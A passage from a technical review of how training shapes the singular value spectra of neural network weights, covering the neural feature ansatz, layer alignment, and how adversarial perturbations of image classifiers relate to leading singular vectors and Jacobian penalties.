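This holds late in training, for SGD with a fixed learning rate and μλ below 0.5. It also requires the ratio of the layer's norms at successive steps to approach 1, which Galanti and colleagues checked in several networks. They don't assume anything about the images or the starting weights, or that training reaches a minimum.

This generality makes the bound very loose. With batches of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the permitted rank of a dense layer is about 3.8 million, far higher than the rank of any such layer. A network 10,000 units wide was trained with batches of 6 and λ = 0.008 to provide a case where the bound does limit the rank. For ε = 0.3, the bound for this network is about 7,100.

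Their experiments are more informative. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and counted how many singular values of each stacked kernel matrix exceeded a thousandth of the largest. The average count fell when they used smaller batches, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay, as the formula predicts. Without weight decay, batch size had very little effect. VGG-16 and a small vision transformer gave similar results.

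A simpler explanation for the same trends is that the networks were trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so smaller batches meant more steps and therefore more shrinkage of the random starting weights. The paper also reports that the singular values in each layer fall into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and that the number in each group hardly depends on the batch size. The task may well determine how many directions stay large, while the batch size and weight decay determine how far the others shrink.

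Forgetting also complicates the view of Thamm and colleagues that the random-looking bulk is left over from initialization. With the ordinary settings above and a constant learning rate, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 would shrink the starting weights to about 0.04 per cent of their original size (they shrink less if the learning rate drops during training, as it usually does). A bulk in such a network would have to come mostly from later steps. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. If the gradient is negligible and the noise from random batches is equal in all directions, the squared singular values change at random but repel each other. That repulsion would produce the same scarcity of small gaps that Thamm and colleagues took as a sign of randomness.

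### One large step can create an outlier

The first gradient step can put an outlier in the spectrum. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a two-layer network with a random first layer, Gaussian inputs and targets that come from a fixed function plus noise. They let the numbers of examples, input dimensions and hidden units grow in proportion. The first step is very close to rank one even though it uses all the examples at once, so a small batch size isn't the reason. At the start the network's outputs are nearly zero, so the error on each example is roughly its target value, and the step moves the weights along the sum of the inputs weighted by their targets. For two equally common classes of images, labelled +1 and −1, this sum points along the difference between the two average images.

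The step adds this direction with strength θ, which is proportional to the learning rate, and doesn't change the bulk. If the layer is square, an outlier appears only when θ is above 1, the same threshold as in the previous section.

Below the threshold, the leading singular vector in input space has no alignment with the linear part of the target function. At θ = 2, the alignment is 0.87 with unlimited training examples, but 0.61 with only as many examples as inputs and a purely linear target. An outlier's singular vector can therefore mix a real pattern with a good deal of sampling noise.

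A network can have the outlier without having learned anything a linear model couldn't. Ba and colleagues proved that at these step sizes, a new read-out trained on the updated first layer can't beat the best linear function of the input. For some targets, the read-out can beat it after a much larger step that grows with the square root of the number of hidden units.

### Spectra of image classifiers during training

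In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) tracked the singular values of networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. They used the effective rank, which is the entropy of the distribution obtained by dividing the singular values by their sum. It is high when the singular values are equal and low when a few dominate.

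Yunis (2026) gives an updated account of these experiments in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*. As VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, the effective rank of nearly all its weight matrices fell. The largest singular values grew fastest, and their singular vectors settled into their final directions first. When he set the smaller half of the singular values to zero in every matrix except the last, the loss stayed close to that of the full network. He also tried weight decay values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. More decay gave a lower effective rank, and with enough decay all the weights collapsed.

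Another experiment kept the images but replaced their labels with random ones, which a large network can memorize. After training, the middle layers of a dense network had a much higher effective rank than with the true labels. VGG-16 showed the same difference less clearly. The optimizer and images were the same, so the concentration must depend partly on the labels. This fits the linear model, where random labels would spread the correlation between inputs and targets over many weak modes.

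The linear model relies on each layer's output singular vectors matching the next layer's input singular vectors, but Yunis found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers of VGG-16. Some alignment appeared among the leading vectors early in training and then became more diffuse. So although the order of learning looks like that of a linear network, the reason for it must be at least partly different.

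A network can begin to generalize before its weights become low rank, so low rank is not always the cause. Yunis trained a 12-layer dense network on MNIST to produce "grokking", where the network fits its training images early but only much later becomes accurate on new ones. The late improvement coincided with a fall in rank. But *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that, for attention weights in two small sequence tasks, the gap between the two largest singular values was still small when the network began to generalize and kept growing long afterwards. Low rank in those tasks was a by-product of continued weight decay. In one run with weight decay, the two values went from 1.39 and 1.36 to 1.24 and less than 0.001, while in runs without it the leading values stayed nearly equal.

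### When the spectrum stays flat

The ResNet-18 experiments suggest that the concentration is often weak without weight decay. But weight decay isn't always necessary. On an arithmetic task, Yunis and colleagues found low-rank weights without it when they trained on 90 per cent of all possible examples, but not when they trained on 30 per cent.

A wide layer can also fit its training data in the lazy regime described earlier, because tiny changes to a great many weights add up to a large change in the output. Wang, Engel and colleagues, in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks* (2023), trained one two-layer network on synthetic data in four ways, always from the same starting weights:

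| Optimizer | Learning rate | Test error | Final spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5 | 0.364 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 0.1 | 0.369 | Unchanged bulk |
| SGD | 22 | 0.238 | Bulk and one outlier |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail |

The two runs with an unchanged bulk did worse than a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights, which learns no new features and had a test error of 0.319. Wang and colleagues proved that, for gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and a wide enough layer, the training error goes to zero while the bulk keeps its shape, although outliers may still appear.

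The last two rows use the same data and architecture, but SGD produced a bulk and an outlier, while Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, produced a heavy tail. The phases that Martin and Mahoney describe therefore depend partly on the optimizer. Wang and colleagues add that their experiments rule out heavy tails as a cause of good generalization.

The Muon optimizer counteracts concentration by giving every direction in an update the same strength. It computes the singular value decomposition of each update, U S Vᵀ, at least approximately, and applies U Vᵀ instead. In the two-mode linear network, the factors b and c of both modes would then grow at the same constant rate. The weak mode's factors only have to reach 1, while the strong mode's have to reach 2, so the weak mode would finish first, when the strong one is at a quarter of its final strength. Early stopping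 would then cut off part of the strong mode instead of the weak one.

In most measurements, Muon flattens the singular value spectrum of the weights. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports a higher stable rank and effective rank with Muon than with Adam at most layers of networks that classify three-dimensional shapes. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves that Muon also gives a higher effective rank than Adam in a simple model when the two are compared at equal training loss. *Muonᵖ* (2026) modifies Muon so that it only partly equalizes the strengths of an update's directions, and the effective rank of the weights then falls much faster than under Muon.

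*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) traces Muon's effects on the weight spectrum and on accuracy mostly to different parts of the update. The study equalized only some of each update's singular values while training on CIFAR-10. Keeping the largest ones from dominating was what kept the weight spectrum flat, but that alone gave only an early lead in accuracy over AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. Equalizing all but the few largest nearly matched the accuracy of full Muon.

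Ordinary optimizers such as AdamW don't always collapse the stable rank of the weights. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW sharply lowered the stable rank of a small language model, while Muon preserved it and reached a lower validation loss. But in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the rank didn't collapse under either optimizer, and AdamW gave the better classifier.

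## How do the weights' singular directions shape the input gradients?

An image affects a network's output only through the product W₁x, where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix. The chain rule therefore gives the input gradient as

g(x) = W₁ᵀ q(x)

where q(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the entries of W₁x. With σᵢ, uᵢ and vᵢ as the singular values and vectors of W₁, this becomes

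g(x) = σ₁(u₁·q) v₁ + σ₂(u₂·q) v₂ + …

The directions vᵢ are the same for every image, and only q varies. So the gradient always lies in the row space of W₁, which is the span of the right singular vectors with non-zero singular values. Averaging g gᵀ over images gives the decomposition that Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, use to study the AGOP:

AGOP = W₁ᵀ K W₁

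where K is the average of q qᵀ.

How much this rules out depends on the layer's shape. In the dense CIFAR-10 layer described earlier, the row space has at most 512 of the 3,072 input dimensions. On average, only a sixth of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the row space. An l2 attack that adds up gradients produces a perturbation entirely within the row space. An l∞ attack usually produces one that lies partly outside it, because taking the sign of each entry changes the vector's direction, but the part outside has no effect on the output.

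If the first layer has as many non-zero singular values as there are pixel values, its weights do not rule out any direction for the input gradient. Most convolutional first layers meet this condition. For example, a layer with 3 input colour channels and 64 output channels has a 64-by-3 matrix at each spatial frequency, and this matrix normally has rank 3. The weights then limit the gradient only through the sizes of the singular values, since the gradient's component along vᵢ is at most σᵢ times the length of q. If K were a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP would be a multiple of W₁ᵀW₁, and its leading eigenvectors would be the leading right singular vectors of W₁. Any other K can change the order of these vectors or mix them.

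Training can also shrink the row space. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) trained ReLU networks on a synthetic target that depends on only 5 directions of a 20-dimensional input. With weight decay, the first layer's singular values took on the same low-rank structure as the target, more clearly with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

### The neural feature ansatz

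Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes W₁ᵀW₁ proportional to the AGOP. This is the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer). Later versions allow a power α:

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ AGOP^α

Raising a symmetric matrix to a power changes its eigenvalues but keeps its eigenvectors. So for any α, the ansatz implies that the right singular vectors of W₁ are the eigenvectors of the AGOP, in the same order. If that is true, we can find the directions to which the classifier responds most on average from the first layer's weights, without any images. The ansatz also covers deeper layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's input.

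The ansatz holds exactly in a two-layer linear network f(x) = W₂W₁x if the layers are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The Jacobian is J = W₂W₁ at every input, so the AGOP (summed over outputs) is

JᵀJ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

and α is 1/2. Balance is a natural condition here. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant, so a network that starts balanced stays balanced, and weight decay shrinks any initial difference exponentially. Tansley and colleagues prove that α is 1/L in a balanced linear network with L layers. If the first layer has singular values 2 and 1, the Jacobian has 4 and 1 with two layers but 32 and 1 with five. Depth exaggerates the first layer's preferences without changing the directions.

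This proof doesn't carry over to ReLU networks, but their training updates give a reason to expect something similar. Each update to W₁ is a sum of terms δxᵀ, and for a network with one output, δ is a multiple of q. The weights therefore grow along the output directions in which q is large. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) proves the ansatz for one step of gradient descent from W₁ = 0. At that point q is the same for every image, so the step gives W₁ = q mᵀ, where m is a sum of the training images weighted by their errors. W₁ᵀW₁ and the AGOP are then both multiples of m mᵀ.

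### Correlations in trained image networks

To test the ansatz, Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices. They trained dense networks on 96-by-96-pixel photographs of faces from CelebA. The first-layer correlation was 0.970 for a network that detects neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiles. In the deeper layers of a rosy-cheeks network, it was above 0.78. For the layer-by-layer comparisons, they subtracted the initial weights before computing WᵀW, so these figures partly describe the change in the weights during training rather than the whole weight matrix.

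One of their networks detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy, but both the first-layer weights and the AGOP were concentrated on the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points, to slightly above chance. So in this case the matrices identified pixels that mattered to the classifier, even when the changes were much larger than an adversarial perturbation.

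For convolutional layers, Beaglehole and colleagues compared the stacked kernel matrix with a patch AGOP, which uses the gradient with respect to each small patch the kernels cover and averages over positions and images. In AlexNet and VGG13 trained on ImageNet, the correlation between the two was above 0.9 for every convolutional layer, and the correlations were lower before training. In similar models without a neural network, the leading eigenvectors of the patch AGOP looked like edge detectors.

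A direction in patch space is a pattern within a small window, such as 3-by-3. The gradient of the whole image sums the gradients of overlapping patches, which can reinforce or cancel each other, and it may be large in one corner and nearly zero elsewhere. The patch correlations therefore don't show that the singular vectors of the full convolution, which are waves across the image, match the leading eigenvectors of the full-image AGOP.

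If the ansatz holds, the singular structure of the weights also affects how a network groups images. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník et al., 2024) found that, in networks trained from small initial weights, multiplying by the right singular vectors and singular values caused most of the reduction in within-class spread. But a match between the two matrices doesn't mean only a few directions matter. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole et al., 2024) reports a close match in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where the learned features are not low-rank.

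### How much does a high correlation prove?

W₁ᵀW₁ and W₁ᵀKW₁ are correlated partly because both contain W₁. To measure how much of the correlation this explains, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. This lowered the correlation from 0.93 to 0.53 in a synthetic task, and they saw the same effect on CelebA. A correlation of about 0.5 can therefore arise with no alignment between K and the left singular vectors of W₁, and the rest comes from alignment that training produces.

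They also repeated the comparison using the change in the weights since the start of training instead of the weights themselves. The correlations were consistently higher, and close to 1 early in training, in dense networks on several image datasets and in VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. With large initial weights, the ansatz can thus describe what a network has learned but poorly describe its actual weights, which are what matter for predicting gradients.

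A high correlation can even occur when the two matrices disagree about directions. A counterexample from Tansley and colleagues uses the function f(x) = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0). A network with two hidden ReLU units computes it with the identity matrix as W₁, so the layer stretches every direction equally. If the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants, the gradient is (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0) equally often, which gives

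AGOP = ¼ × [2 1; 1 2]

The matrix [1/2, 1/4; 1/4, 1/2] (a semicolon separates the rows) has eigenvalues 3/4 along (1, 1) and 1/4 along (1, −1), so the network has a preferred direction. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Yet the matrix has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the identity, and the Pearson correlation of their entries is 1. This is an extreme case because each matrix has only four entries, but it shows why a correlation should be checked against the eigenvectors.

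The same function also has a representation that satisfies the ansatz. Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and an output weight of zero leaves f unchanged but makes W₁ᵀW₁ equal to [2 1; 1 2], which is proportional to the AGOP. The function therefore doesn't determine the weights, and the ansatz can hold only because of how training selects them.

### What holds at the end of training

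Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derive a relation that must hold when training with weight decay reaches a stationary point. For training example i, let hᵢ be the input to a layer and δᵢ the derivative of that example's loss with respect to Whᵢ. With n examples and a penalty of (λ/2)‖W‖_F², the derivative of the total loss with respect to W is zero when

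λW + (1/n) Σ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0

Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and rearranging gives the theorem:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (Wᵀδᵢ) hᵢᵀ

By the chain rule, Wᵀδᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. In the first layer, it is the input gradient gᵢ of the loss, and hᵢ is the image xᵢ. For a single right singular vector vₖ, the theorem then becomes

σₖ² = −(1/(nλ)) Σ (vₖ·gᵢ)(vₖ·xᵢ)

The sum measures how fast the loss would change if every image's component along vₖ were magnified by the same percentage. A direction keeps a large singular value only if magnifying the component along it further would lower the loss by enough to offset weight decay. A pixel that is zero in every training image, such as a black corner pixel, must end up with zero weights.

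Unlike the ansatz, the theorem involves the images as well as the gradients. The same singular value can come from large gradient components along vₖ combined with small image components, or the reverse. We therefore can't determine how sensitive the classifier is along vₖ from the first layer's spectrum alone, even at the end of training.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the theorem on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until they fitted the training data. At the end of training, WᵀW generally correlated better with the theorem's sum than with the AGOP. On CIFAR-10, however, the correlation with that sum stayed low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The theorem describes where training can converge, so it is of little use for a network that stops training early or has no weight decay.

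It also helps explain why the ansatz usually works. For a family of kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing an input with the training examples, both the AGOP and a version of the theorem's sum can be written as sums over pairs of training examples, with the same terms but different weights on the pairs. In a modular arithmetic task, the two sets of pair weights were nearly proportional, with an R² of 0.987.

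The theorem's relation can hold where the AGOP's fails. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a small network with squared activations on the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly all the data was at the point (1, 1, 0, 0), where the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP was concentrated on the first two inputs. But fitting the tiny share of examples spread over other points required larger weights on x₃ and x₄, whose product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the theorem's sum and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

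The data are artificial, but the mechanism could matter for image classifiers too. A first layer may have a large singular value for a direction that matters only for rare images, and the gradients at typical images may have only a small component along it. In that case, the leading eigenvector of the AGOP is a better candidate than v₁ for a fixed perturbation that affects many images. A later section examines this idea.

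### When do the layers' gains multiply?

The spectral norm of a linear network's Jacobian is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. It reaches this bound only if, at each layer after the first, a leading right singular vector of the weight matrix matches the leading left singular vector of the product of the earlier layers' matrices. In a ReLU network, the active units must also pass that vector on without loss. The layers' singular values do not determine whether either condition holds.

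Two layers with singular values 4 and 0.5 are enough to show the effect. Let W₁ = [4 0; 0 0.5]. If W₂ is the same matrix, the layers are aligned, and their product is [16 0; 0 0.25]. If W₂ is [0.5 0; 0 4], the layers are crossed, and the product is [2 0; 0 2], which stretches all directions equally. The spectra of the individual layers are identical in both cases. Rotating the output of W₁ before it enters W₂ gives the cases in between:

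| Angle between the layers' leading directions | Singular values of the product | Alignment of its leading input direction with v₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (aligned) | 16 and 0.25 | 1 |
| 45° | 11.5 and 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 80° | 3.79 and 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 90° (crossed) | 2 and 2 | No leading direction |

The Jacobian's norm falls well before its leading input direction changes much. At 80 degrees, the largest singular value is less than a quarter of the bound, but the leading input direction is still close to the first layer's v₁. A first layer with one dominant singular value can therefore predict that direction fairly well even when the product of norms is a poor estimate of the Jacobian's size. This advantage shrinks with many layers or many similar singular values.

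The bound becomes looser with depth, as random layers show. A large square layer with Glorot initialization has a spectral norm of about 2, so the bound for ten such layers is 1,024. According to random matrix theory, the product of ten independent Gaussian layers with no ReLUs between them has a spectral norm of only about 5.3, because the leading directions of successive layers are almost perpendicular.

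Balanced linear networks are at the other extreme. The condition W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, which also made the ansatz exact, means that the left singular vectors of W₁ are right singular vectors of W₂ with the same singular values, so the gains multiply exactly. Trained image classifiers lie in between. Yunis found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers of VGG-16, which suggests that the bound is far from tight there. Penalties on the layers' norms, covered in a later section, lower this bound but don't control the alignment.

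### Stretching from layer to layer

A theory from the study of dynamical systems treats the layers as steps in time and asks how far apart two nearby inputs move. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, use the finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent,

(1/k) log σ₁(Jₖ(x))

where Jₖ is the derivative of the output of layer k with respect to the input. This is the average logarithmic growth per layer in the most stretched direction. It measures the combined map, so it distinguishes the aligned and crossed layers above: with natural logarithms, the exponent after two layers is 1.39 for the aligned pair and 0.35 for the crossed pair.

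Earlier experiments had found large exponents near decision boundaries. Panahi and colleagues ask when this must happen, and their answer depends on the stage of the network and the training loss. They assume two equally common classes whose inputs follow round Gaussian distributions with the same variance s². If the class means are a distance d apart, the ideal probability of one class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where r is the signed distance from the boundary and α = d/s² (not the exponent of the ansatz). The table gives the stretching for d = 2 and s = 1:

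| Output | Stretching | At the boundary | At a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | αp(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Score trained with squared error on labels ±1 | 2αp(1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Score trained with cross-entropy | α | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three outputs have the same boundary, and the most stretched direction is always perpendicular to it. The score trained with cross-entropy is equally sensitive everywhere, and its probability looks less sensitive away from the boundary only because the final function flattens out there.

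With three classes, even the probability's stretching can be smallest at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues prove this for three Gaussian classes with equally spaced means. At a boundary point where the two leading classes each have probability a, stretching is at a local maximum across the boundary if a is above about 0.379. If a is lower, as it is near the point where all three classes meet, stretching is at a local minimum. The leading direction is perpendicular to the boundary in both cases. So the direction of greatest stretching can point straight at another class even when the amount of stretching doesn't indicate that a boundary is near.

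Earlier in the network, the hidden layers may stretch directions that don't affect the final layer's output. In one of their examples, the two hidden values are tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and the final layer uses only the first. At the boundary, x₁ = 0, the hidden stretching is 1.01 and the part that reaches the score is 1. At x₁ = 1, the hidden stretching rises to 2.04, but the part that reaches the score falls to 0.42. The hidden stretching alone would suggest that the second point is about twice as sensitive, but the score responds less than half as strongly there.

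This can happen in trained networks too. Panahi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the two-moons problem, in which two crescent-shaped classes interlock in a plane. With ordinary training, 924 of 4,813 test points had more hidden stretching than the nearest point on the boundary. They then added a penalty on stretching that the final layer ignores and another that encourages the remaining stretching to peak at the boundary. Together, the penalties reduced this number to 6 with almost no change in accuracy. The experiments use two-dimensional inputs and very small networks, and the theorems concern where stretching peaks at a given stage, so these results don't establish how fast stretching grows with depth in an image classifier.

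## Do the perturbations of a single image follow the leading singular vectors?

A CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten scores from 3,072 pixel values, so its Jacobian at any image has ten rows, one gradient per class, and a rank of at most ten. To first order, a perturbation changes the scores only through its component in the span of those ten gradients. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues from this that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank, since classifiers have far fewer classes than pixels. The predicted class depends only on the differences between scores, and to first order these change along at most nine independent directions.

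A single l2 gradient step is a combination of the Jacobian's ten right singular vectors, so its squared alignments with them add up to 1. If the step were spread evenly over the ten, its alignment with each would be 0.32. A random perturbation typically has an alignment of about 0.014 with any fixed direction. An alignment of 0.3 with the leading singular vector is therefore more than twenty times the chance level, but it doesn't show that the attack aligns more closely with that vector than with the other nine.

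We can expect perturbations to show some preference for the leading singular vectors because the weight on vᵢ in the input gradient is σᵢ(uᵢ·a), where a is the output direction the attacker targets. If a has equal components along all the uᵢ, the squared alignment of the gradient with v₁ is σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which is 1 divided by the Jacobian's stable rank. A stable rank of 2 would then give an alignment of 0.71 after one step. The alignment can be much lower if a is nearly perpendicular to u₁, as in the worked example in the first section.

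Real attacks leave the ten-dimensional span in two ways. An l∞ attack replaces the gradient g with the signs of its entries, and the alignment between the two is

‖g‖₁ / (√n ‖g‖₂)

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and n is the number of pixel values. If the entries follow a bell curve, this is about 0.80, so 36 per cent of the step's squared length lies in directions other than g. Even an l∞ attack whose gradient pointed exactly along v₁ would then have an alignment of only 0.80 with it. Iterative attacks also leave the span, because the Jacobian changes when the image crosses into another linear region. Ten l2 steps could use ten different Jacobians and up to 100 directions, though that is still only 3 per cent of the dimensions of the image space.

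### PGD as a power method

The power method finds the leading singular vectors of a matrix J without computing the full decomposition. It starts from a random input direction v and repeats two operations:

1. Multiply v by J and scale the result to length one, which gives an output direction u.
2. Multiply u by Jᵀ and scale the result to length one, which gives a new v.

Each round multiplies the component of v along vᵢ by σᵢ² before the rescaling, so the leading component soon dominates. For the layer with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 in the first section, a starting vector with equal components has an alignment of 0.58 with v₁. This rises to 0.994 after one round and 0.9999 after two.

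Roth and colleagues noticed that PGD has nearly the same structure as the power method. At each step, PGD runs the perturbed image forward through the network and differentiates the attacker's loss with respect to the scores, which gives an output direction u. It then performs the second operation of the power method, multiplying u by Jᵀ in a backward pass to get the input gradient.

The loss determines whether the forward pass matches the first operation of the power method. Suppose the attacker maximizes the l2 distance between the scores of the perturbed and original images. The derivative of that distance with respect to the perturbed scores, u, is the change in the scores, scaled to length one. Within one linear region, the change is exactly Jδ, where δ is the current perturbation, so u is the vector the power method would compute from δ.

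PGD still differs from the power method because it adds each step to the existing perturbation, whereas the power method replaces v. If the step is very long, however, the old perturbation becomes negligible, and the projection brings the result back to length ε. PGD then carries out the power method and converges to εv₁ or −εv₁.

The theorem that Roth and colleagues prove is about training, and it has three conditions:

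- All permitted perturbations of the image stay inside one linear region.
- The step size of the attack tends to infinity.
- The attack maximizes the l_q norm of the difference between the perturbed and original scores.

Adversarial training with an l_p limit on the perturbation is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the (p, q) operator norm of the Jacobian J at each training image. This norm is the largest l_q norm that Jv can have when v has an l_p norm of one. The proof covers p and q equal to 1, 2 or ∞. With p = q = 2, the operator norm is the spectral norm, and the best perturbation lies along v₁.

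With an l∞ limit, the best perturbation is a pattern of plus and minus signs instead of an ordinary singular vector. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) had already used a power method for generalized singular vectors to build perturbations that work on many images, which the next section covers. Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for p = ∞ with q = 1 or 2, so the power method may stop at a perturbation that is only locally optimal. For p = q = ∞, the exact maximum is easy to find because it is given by the signs of the class gradient with the largest sum of absolute entries.

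### Cross-entropy selects its own output direction

Most attacks maximize cross-entropy instead of a distance between scores. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. With two classes, this is a multiple of the same vector for every input of a given class, (−1, 1) if the first class is correct. Every l2 step inside a linear region then points along the gradient of the margin, and further steps don't bring the perturbation closer to v₁. With more classes, the derivative can change direction as probability shifts among the wrong classes, but it still depends on which class is correct.

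In the worked example, an attack that maximizes the change in all three outputs would converge to v₁. To flip the class, it would need a step about three and a half times as long as an attack on the score would.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) makes a similar distinction for networks that predict brain activity from images. To first order, perturbing an image along the leading right singular vector produces the largest total change in the predicted responses, while an attack that targets the predicted response of one small volume of the brain maximizes that single output.

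So the theorem doesn't imply that cross-entropy attacks follow v₁. They follow it only if the differences between classes have large components along the leading output directions, and whether they do has to be measured.

### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a larger WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with clean test accuracies of 93.5 and 96.3 per cent. They perturbed images with ten steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. They limited the perturbations to an l2 norm of 1.75 or an l∞ norm of 8/255, the smallest limits at which almost every perturbed image fooled the standard network.

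To get the spectra, they computed a Jacobian at each of 200 random test images and at the perturbed versions of those images. For each Jacobian, they held the active units fixed, ran many slightly altered copies of the image through the network, and fitted a matrix to the results by linear regression. A full singular value decomposition of that matrix gave all the directions instead of only the first.

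The perturbations aligned most strongly with the leading singular vectors, and the alignment fell steadily down the spectrum. This held for the standard network and for every network trained with a defence. A random network didn't show the same strong alignment.

Roth and colleagues took these singular vectors from the Jacobian of the penultimate layer, not from a weight matrix or the Jacobian of the ten scores. The final layer combines the penultimate layer's outputs, called features, into scores. It could in principle ignore the feature direction that an image change affects most, but the measured alignment suggests that it usually doesn't.

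A separate experiment on 2,000 test images measured how closely perturbations of different sizes aligned with the leading singular vector of the score Jacobian. For every training method, alignment fell as the perturbations grew, as one would expect if larger perturbations leave the region where the Jacobian at the original image is accurate. Alignment was higher for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones.

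The adversarially trained networks were also much closer to linear around the test images, staying nearly linear up to the perturbation size used in training, even in adversarial directions. More of their units kept the same state when the image changed. In the standard network, the Jacobian's largest singular value became large close to the image, so the Jacobian soon becomes quite different as an attack moves away from its starting point. The leading singular vector at the original image is therefore a better guide to attacks on robust networks than on standard ones.

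Roth and colleagues use the alignment with leading singular vectors to explain why training against single-step attacks gives little protection against iterative ones. They argue that one gradient computation is one round of the power method, which usually isn't enough to find v₁. This can be only part of the explanation for cross-entropy attacks, since further steps inside a linear region need not approach v₁. Recomputing the Jacobian as the input moves also helps iterative attacks.

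### Penalties on the Jacobian and on the layers

If adversarial training works by reducing the Jacobian's norm at the training images, a direct penalty on that norm should give similar robustness. Roth and colleagues tested this with a penalty on the spectral norm of the Jacobian, which they estimated at each training image by the power method. They compared it with a penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which doesn't depend on the images. They tuned both so that clean accuracy would be roughly the same as with adversarial training. For the seven-layer network, the results were:

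| Training method | Clean accuracy | Jacobian's singular values at test images | Robustness to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | Large | Low |
| Adversarial training (l2) | 83.6% | Much smaller | Much higher |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's norm | 84.6% | Much smaller | Same as adversarial training |
| Penalty on the layers' norms | 81.5% | Almost unchanged | Little better than standard |

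The WideResNet was also equally robust with adversarial training and with the Jacobian penalty, at clean accuracies of 91.8 and 91.3 per cent. Networks trained on various mixtures of the two methods behaved alike too. The adversarial training in these experiments used cross-entropy and a finite step size, neither of which the theorem covers. When Roth and colleagues increased the step size, robustness rose at first and then levelled off. The equivalence thus seems to hold approximately even well outside the theorem's conditions, at least for these networks and perturbation sizes.

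The last row of the table is the most relevant to weight spectra. Penalizing the layers' largest singular values lowered clean accuracy by 12 points but hardly changed the spectrum of the Jacobian at the test images. Running ten power-method rounds per training step instead of the usual one made no difference, so poor estimates of the layers' norms don't explain this result. Training can evidently lower the product of the layers' norms, which is only a loose bound on the Jacobian's norm, without making the network much less sensitive at the test images.

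### Building a perturbation from singular vectors

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) build perturbations from singular vectors, instead of running an attack and measuring its alignment with them afterwards. They do this for a demanding attack, which has to make a network rank K chosen classes at the top in a chosen order. With K = 3, for example, the network might have to score "car" highest, then "tree", then "table" for a photograph of a dog.

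Each required ordering is a condition on the difference between two scores. RisingAttacK replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, so each condition becomes a linear inequality in the pixels. The gradients of the score differences form the rows of a matrix called the adversarial Jacobian. To keep the matrix small, the method includes only some of the non-target classes, which leaves 6K rows for K targets. For a single target on ImageNet, the matrix has 6 rows and 150,528 columns, one for each pixel value.

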